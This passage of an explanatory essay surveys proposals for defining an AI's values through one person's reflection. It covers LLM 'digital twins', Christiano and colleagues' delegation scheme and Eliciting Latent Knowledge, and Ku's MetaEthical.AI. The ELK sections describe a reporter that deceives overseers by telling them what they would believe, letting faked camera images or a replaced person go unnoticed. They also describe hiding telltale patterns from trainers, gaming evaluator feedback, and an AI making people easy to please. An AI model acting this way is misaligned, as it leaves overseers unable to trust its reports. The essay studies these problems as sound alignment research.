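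There is little direct evidence about which urn Ada resembles. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* points out that philosophers have argued about ethics for thousands of years and still disagree even about its methods. This is evidence against a beacon that everyone sees quickly. It is weaker evidence against the idea that one person would reach the same conclusions on different runs, since the philosophers were different people and none of them had centuries to deliberate.

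Surveys show that opinions are noisy over short periods. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had 1,052 Americans answer the same questions twice, two weeks apart. On the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about attitudes and behaviour, they gave the same answer only 81% of the time. Some may have thought the questions over in the meantime, but most of the changes were probably noise, which might or might not average out over a longer period.

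A better experiment would give each person the same hard moral question and the same arguments in a random order, then ask for their view after a day, a month and a year. If the effect of the order faded, that would be some evidence that reflection corrects early accidents, though a year is much shorter than a century.

The dispute also affects how accurate an emulation has to be. If nearly all careful thinkers end up agreeing, a crude emulation of Ada would be enough, and so would a good emulation of her neighbour. If Ada's own runs reach very different conclusions, even a perfect emulation gives a spread of answers. Accuracy about Ada in particular is most valuable when her runs mostly agree with each other but not with other people's.

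### Language-model imitations of particular people

Candidate (d), the statistical imitation, already exists in a rough form. Researchers can give a large language model, a program trained to predict text, information about somebody and instruct it to answer as that person would. Zanichelli and colleagues contrast an emulation with a model trained on a person's diary. The model can copy the writer's style and opinions, but the diary contains far less information than the brain that produced it. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model will probably invent one, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it had none.

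In the 2024 experiment, an AI interviewer talked to each of the 1,052 participants for two hours, and the transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. Park and colleagues put each participant's full transcript into a language model's instructions and asked it the survey questions. The model's answer matched the participant's 68.85% of the time, compared with about 27% for random guessing. Participants gave the same answer 81.25% of the time when asked again, and dividing the first rate by this one gives the often-quoted figure of 85%. On average, the model got about 55 of the 177 questions wrong, while participants changed their own answers to about 33.

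Much of the success didn't depend on knowing the individual. Imitations given only someone's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71% on the same adjusted scale, which means they got roughly 58% of answers right. Those four facts therefore accounted for about three quarters of the improvement over guessing. In games played for money, where participants could cooperate or keep the money for themselves, the adjusted correlation was only 0.66, and the interviews didn't significantly reduce the average error.

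*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* appeared in a revised version in April 2026 under the title *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*. The revised abstract gives figures of 83% for imitations based on interviews, 82% for those based on survey answers, 86% for those based on both, and 74% for those based on demographic facts alone. Using both interviews and survey answers therefore gained only 12 points over using demographic facts alone.

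Later work looks more closely at whether a "digital twin", as researchers call such an imitation, captures anything specific to the person. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tests twins on 17 tasks, 16 of them classic experiments on biases in judgement, that the same people had done more than once. It measures how often a twin gets an answer right and, separately, how well the twin reproduces one person's pattern of high and low answers. These results can differ. A twin that answers 3 to every question on a scale from 1 to 5 will rarely be far off, but its answers contain no information about the person. The study also checks whether a twin's errors depend on the person's answer. The errors of a twin that always answers 3 do, because it is 2 points too high for everyone who answers 1 and 2 points too low for everyone who answers 5.

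*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested how well models could predict people's scores on five personality traits from text those people had written. Many models' predictions stayed close to the population average or to the model's own default predictions, even when the average error was low. The clearest individual-level results came from only a few combinations of model and trait, and GPT-4 was the most convincing case. A population average is least useful for predicting people with unusual views, and someone who thinks about population ethics for a century may well develop such views.

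Even a perfect score on such tests would be weak evidence about question 1,001, because the surveys only measure what people think now. Suppose Ada spends a year studying 1,000 moral questions and changes her mind about 50 of them. An imitation that repeats her old answers would score 95% while missing every change. To test an imitation for this purpose, researchers would have to score it on the changes alone. They could do that for a year of study, but not for a century, because nobody can supply the real answers.

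Long simulations cause further problems. *Generative Agents*, an earlier system by Park and colleagues, filled a small virtual town with 25 simulated characters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such characters lose coherence within hours of simulated time unless they can retrieve old memories and periodically reflect on them. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023) warns that the characters may all begin to behave alike in prolonged simulations. If a hundred imitations of different people came to agree about population ethics, their shared language model would be a simpler explanation than reflection leading different people to the same view.

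An imitation of Ada would have the same weakness. Suppose it starts from a 6,500-word interview and writes 10,000 words of reflection a day. After a year, Ada's own words make up less than 0.2% of the text it works from, and the language model has written the rest.

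## Definitions that refer to actual people or to a brain's decision algorithm

An imitation or emulation can stand in for Ada only as well as its builders have modeled her. Two other proposals change the pointer so that nobody has to fit a program to her record. One refers to people she might actually become, and the other to the decision procedure her brain carries out.

### Asking tomorrow's Ada

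Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) sketch the first proposal in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They assume an AI, M, that predicts the consequences of its possible actions and honestly answers simple questions about them. Ada can't say today how good the far future would be, but she can judge what would happen to her over the next 24 hours, and the procedure requires no harder judgment than that.

1. M considers the worlds that its possible actions would lead to. They contain many people Ada might trust to judge in her place, including different versions of herself tomorrow.
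2. Ada questions M about these people and picks her favourite, H1. If tomorrow's Ada misses a meal when M leaves the door unlocked and gets fed when M locks it, Ada will probably pick the one who eats.
3. H1 picks H2 from the same worlds, H2 picks H3, and so on. H1 doesn't exist yet, so M has to predict her choice.
4. After a very long chain, M reaches a final delegate, H_limit, and chooses its action by predicting how much H_limit would like it.

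The utility of an outcome is therefore M's prediction of H_limit's opinion of it. In a world with chance events, each step picks a probability distribution over people instead of one person. Christiano and colleagues would also let every delegate express views about the world.

M could not predict H_limit's opinions in any detail. But H_limit would presumably be unhappy if people had lost all their power, so M should keep people safe, gain resources for them, and wait while they work out what they want. This reasoning depends on several assumptions, including that an AI can gain influence while keeping people safe and fairly happy.

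If Ada delegates once a day, a century takes about 36,500 steps. Even a 1-in-100,000 chance of a serious mistake at each step would give a 31% chance of at least one. Christiano and colleagues accept this kind of risk because people already live with it. Everyone's choices today affect who they will be tomorrow. That seems a fair reply about Ada's own mistakes, but M can also mispredict her choices, and ordinary life has no equivalent risk.

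The lookup table (b) is no longer a candidate, because M doesn't search for programs that match a record. Ada now sets the standard of sameness, since she decides whether tomorrow's Ada is close enough to trust. She may prefer to trust a friend or a machine instead. If one of her successors delegates to program (e), that program counts because somebody in the chain chose it, so the definition doesn't need a general theory of when two programs are the same.

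### Why Christiano left the 2012 version

Christiano changed the 2012 definition mainly because an AI capable of gaining power might still be unable to reason about anything so abstract. The new version relies on easy predictions about people and on predictions about the future that any power-seeking AI would have to make anyway.

His lesser worry was that the hypothetical people in the 2012 version were so unlike anyone real that they might reach bad conclusions, or just different ones. The people in the 2021 version live in the real world, with an AI defending them. Ideally, they would have no reason to think they were hypothetical people whose job was to work out the utility function.

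In an online discussion, a questioner doubted that the new version avoids these problems. H_limit may live in a world that M considers very unlikely, and an AI can gain power without predicting such worlds well. H_limit is also busy with her own life, so to get her opinion on what M should do today, M might have to put a copy of her in a virtual room and explain the situation. The definition would then depend on a strange hypothetical person again.

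Christiano replied that he wanted delegates as similar as possible to people who will really exist, and that M would ideally ask them only about their own future. If M then couldn't give them what they wanted, it would consider a different action today. He admitted that this might not fully work. An older and wiser Ada might regret something in her past but keep quiet, because undoing it would mean she never existed.

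### Choosing among Ada's possible futures

A real Ada can also be manipulated. Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advert made by a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible. Five years after watching it, the viewer decides to devote their time to making paperclips, and nobody who looks back over those years can find anything wrong.

Their remedy is to compare futures. Suppose Ada could have seen any of 1,000 adverts and has no preference among them today. In 999 of the resulting futures, she thinks a world full of paperclips would be terrible, and in the other she is delighted by it. If M averages over all the futures that look equally good to her now, the future in which she is delighted gets only 0.1% of the weight. But M must then predict what would have happened if other people, including attackers, had acted differently, and it is unclear whether an AI could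 make such predictions.

The average can also be wrong. Suppose M considers 1,000 mixtures of gases that Ada could breathe, and 990 of them slowly drive her mad without anyone noticing. The average would then mostly reflect the mad versions of Ada rather than the sane one who breathes ordinary air. Christiano and colleagues would therefore give priority to conditions like those humans are adapted to. This is sensible, but a definition that refers to actual people then still needs a rule about which of their possible futures count.

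M might also try to make people easy to please. To remove that incentive, Christiano and colleagues want the person who evaluates a world to be someone who does not live in it.

### Finding Ada in the AI's own model

All this assumes that M answers honestly, but M's model of the world may have no part labelled "Ada". Most of *Eliciting latent knowledge* is about training a reporter, the part of the AI that answers questions about what its model contains. People can train it only on cases where they are confident of the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those.

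A direct translator expresses in human terms what M's model implies about Ada. A human simulator works out what a person watching the camera would believe and reports that instead.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada eats dinner | Ada eating dinner | "Ada is fine" | "Ada is fine" |
| Somebody visibly tapes a photo of Ada over the lens | The tape, then the photo | "The camera is showing a photo" | "The camera is showing a photo" |
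| A perfect double secretly replaces Ada | Ada eating dinner | "That isn't Ada" | "Ada is fine" |

A human simulator predicts what observers would report about Ada, even when that report would be false, so any decoy that would fool the observers would go undetected.

A preference for simpler programs doesn't reliably favour the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues imagine people inside the Game of Life who see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. To report on an object, the direct translator needs the object's exact pattern of cells, while the human simulator needs only the rules people use to reason about such objects. As objects get bigger, the description of the patterns grows faster than the description of the rules, so the human simulator may eventually be the shorter program.

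Another idea is to look for suspicious correlations. Suppose an AI guarding a diamond considers an action with a 49% chance of faking the camera image and a 1% chance of really protecting the diamond. The diamond will then look safe about half the time. A human who thinks both events equally unlikely will attribute half of these cases to each, so a human simulator will report a 25% chance of tampering and a 25% chance of safety, but almost never both. If the two events were independent, they would coincide about 6% of the time. Trainers could penalize this pattern, but a bad reporter could learn to find such patterns and adjust its answers to hide them.

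The reporter doesn't have to explain everything. If Bob picks the number 7 because tiny machines nudged one of his neurons, "chance" is an acceptable explanation. But if a machine has replaced part of his brain and makes him say that Paris is the capital of France, "he learned it at school" is the wrong explanation, even though he would have given the same answer without the machine. This standard is stricter than input-output equivalence because it also depends on why the person gives the answer.

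### Work on the problem in 2025 and 2026

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is always correct during training. An agent that predicts the evaluator's verdict can earn the same rewards as an honest one. Such training may still succeed, and the theorem doesn't rule out methods that examine the AI's internals. But Friedl and colleagues assume that every question names a variable in a shared model of the environment, so translating "Ada" into M's terms is a further problem.

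*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model on many levels of oversight quality, then asking it, when it is deployed, for the answers an ideal evaluator would approve. Real trainers are not ideal evaluators, so success depends on how the model extrapolates from the levels it has seen. It might extrapolate to the truth, or to the beliefs of a slightly more careful human.

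*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) models the evaluator's beliefs about the AI's behaviour, so if the evaluator would miss some feature of that behaviour, the model should miss it too. One speculative way to build such a model is to tell a capable AI to think like a typical human evaluator. Trainers could then interpret a person's approval based on what that person believed had happened. The method assumes that the AI is capable enough for its concepts to translate exactly into human ones.

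*Natural Latents* (2025) asks what would guarantee such a translation, since two models can make identical predictions with completely different internal structures. It cites evidence that concepts often converge in practice. People understand each other, neural networks seem to contain many human concepts, and researchers have had some success merging separate networks. This is encouraging for a concept like "person", but it is less clear that it helps with "the real Ada", because a perfect double of her is also a person.

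### Ku's MetaEthical.AI

June Ku's *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* changes the pointer in a different way. It presents MetaEthical.AI, a value definition written as computer code. The code assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult human brains in it. For each brain, the code first looks for a decision algorithm, which describes the brain in terms of beliefs and preferences instead of physical states.

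A decision algorithm fits only if some function f translates brain states into its states in such a way that two routes agree. Roughly,

f(the brain's next state) = the algorithm's next state after f(the brain's current state).

Suppose f translates Ada's current brain state as "wants soup and believes there is some in the kitchen", and her next one as "decides to go to the kitchen". The algorithm must then make the same decision from the same desire and belief. The test covers her responses to all possible inputs, not just those she receives.

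Many algorithms could pass, so Ku's outline, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, adds further criteria. The best algorithm

- greatly compresses the rules by which the brain changes from one state to the next
- has coherent probabilities
- is good at pursuing its own preferences, including higher-order preferences about what to value and how to decide
- explains as much of the brain as possible.

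These criteria can conflict. One algorithm might explain 95% of what Ada does but attribute incoherent beliefs to her, while another explains 80% and attributes coherent ones. The code has to specify how much weight each criterion gets, and different weights might yield different preferences for the same brain.

Ku combines Chalmers's account of implementation with the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for explaining something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. Chalmers's conditions allow one object to implement several computations, so Ku needs the extra criteria to select among them. These criteria probably exclude the rock, because a mapping that lists its states one by one compresses nothing. The criterion about pursuing preferences well rules out the exact opposite of Ada's preferences, as PreDCA's score does. It can't rule out the account on which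 she wants to do whatever she in fact does, so Ku needs the other criteria for that, or the requirement that preferences correspond to something in her brain.

The second stage derives Ada's values from the algorithm. Ku wants the values the algorithm would arrive at if it decided better by its own higher-order standards, without unrelated distortions such as noise and bias. The code simulates every possible continuation of Ada and combines their utility functions. A continuation gets more weight if it meets those standards well, if its values have changed with little distortion, and if it is likely.

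For example, suppose the three weights are multiplied together. In one continuation, Ada studies the arguments and concludes "no", with weights of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1. In another, a drug makes her agree with whoever spoke last and she says "yes", with weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. The products are 0.072 and 0.018, so the first continuation counts four times as much even though it is less likely. A social welfare function, which combines different preferences into one ranking, then produces a compromise between Ada's values and other people's.

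Ku thinks this is cleaner than Christiano's 2012 definition, which simulates whole people with all their biases. The simulated people might never overcome their moral blind spots, or their strange circumstances might slowly drive them insane.

### Objections to Ku's definition

One commenter asked how to recognize a distortion, since what one person considers a bias another may consider a taste, and much of what makes people unique lies in their distortions. Ku replied that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's higher-order criteria. The rule is clear, but it depends heavily on those criteria. If Ada has hardly any settled views about how to change her mind, nearly every change in her values will count as a distortion.

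Another commenter used the example of a thermostat, in which a metal spring opens and closes a switch. Nobody can tell from the spring alone whether the thermostat is meant to heat a room or cool it, because that depends on what the switch controls. What a brain wants may similarly depend on its surroundings. Ku answers that the simplest mental states refer only to sensory input, and that a brain comes to refer to outside things by reasoning about the causes of that input. The commenter also pointed out that a being who knew the position of every particle could predict Ada without mentioning her beliefs or desires. A definition that relies on a decision algorithm being the best explanation of her brain therefore has to specify for whom it is best.

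Others doubted that anyone could carry out the computations. Ku said that only Kolmogorov complexity is strictly uncomputable and that a finite approximation could replace it, although the other computations might take an absurdly long time. Such impracticality matters less for a definition than for a working system.

A more serious gap is that Ku assumes a model of the world is already available, perhaps from an oracle or the AI. If it comes from the AI, somebody still has to find the brains in it, which is the problem Christiano and colleagues were trying to solve. The code would assign a decision algorithm to a decoy's brain as it would to Ada's.

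### Whether the deliberation has to happen

In Ku's definition, the deliberation only has to be mathematically defined. Ada's brain exists, but most of the continuations of it will never happen. Once the code has a model of her brain, her rational values don't depend on whether she survives. PreDCA likewise infers a user's preferences from a program, without the user having to reflect first.

The 2021 proposal uses both predicted and actual deliberation. M has to act before the delegates have lived, so it relies on predictions, and many of the people it considers belong to worlds it won't bring about. But if the plan works, M keeps Ada safe and she actually goes on thinking. Her thinking can then correct M, which a deliberation that never takes place can't do. Suppose M predicts that she will eventually answer "no" to question 1,001, but after decades of reflection she says "yes". M can then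 change course, as long as it hasn't done anything irreversible.

Real deliberation is also open to accidents and attacks. A marketer can show Ada an advert, but can't reach a continuation of her that exists only in a definition. The real Ada will also deliberate only once, so although M can average over many of her possible futures when it makes predictions, the answer it eventually receives will come from just one of them.
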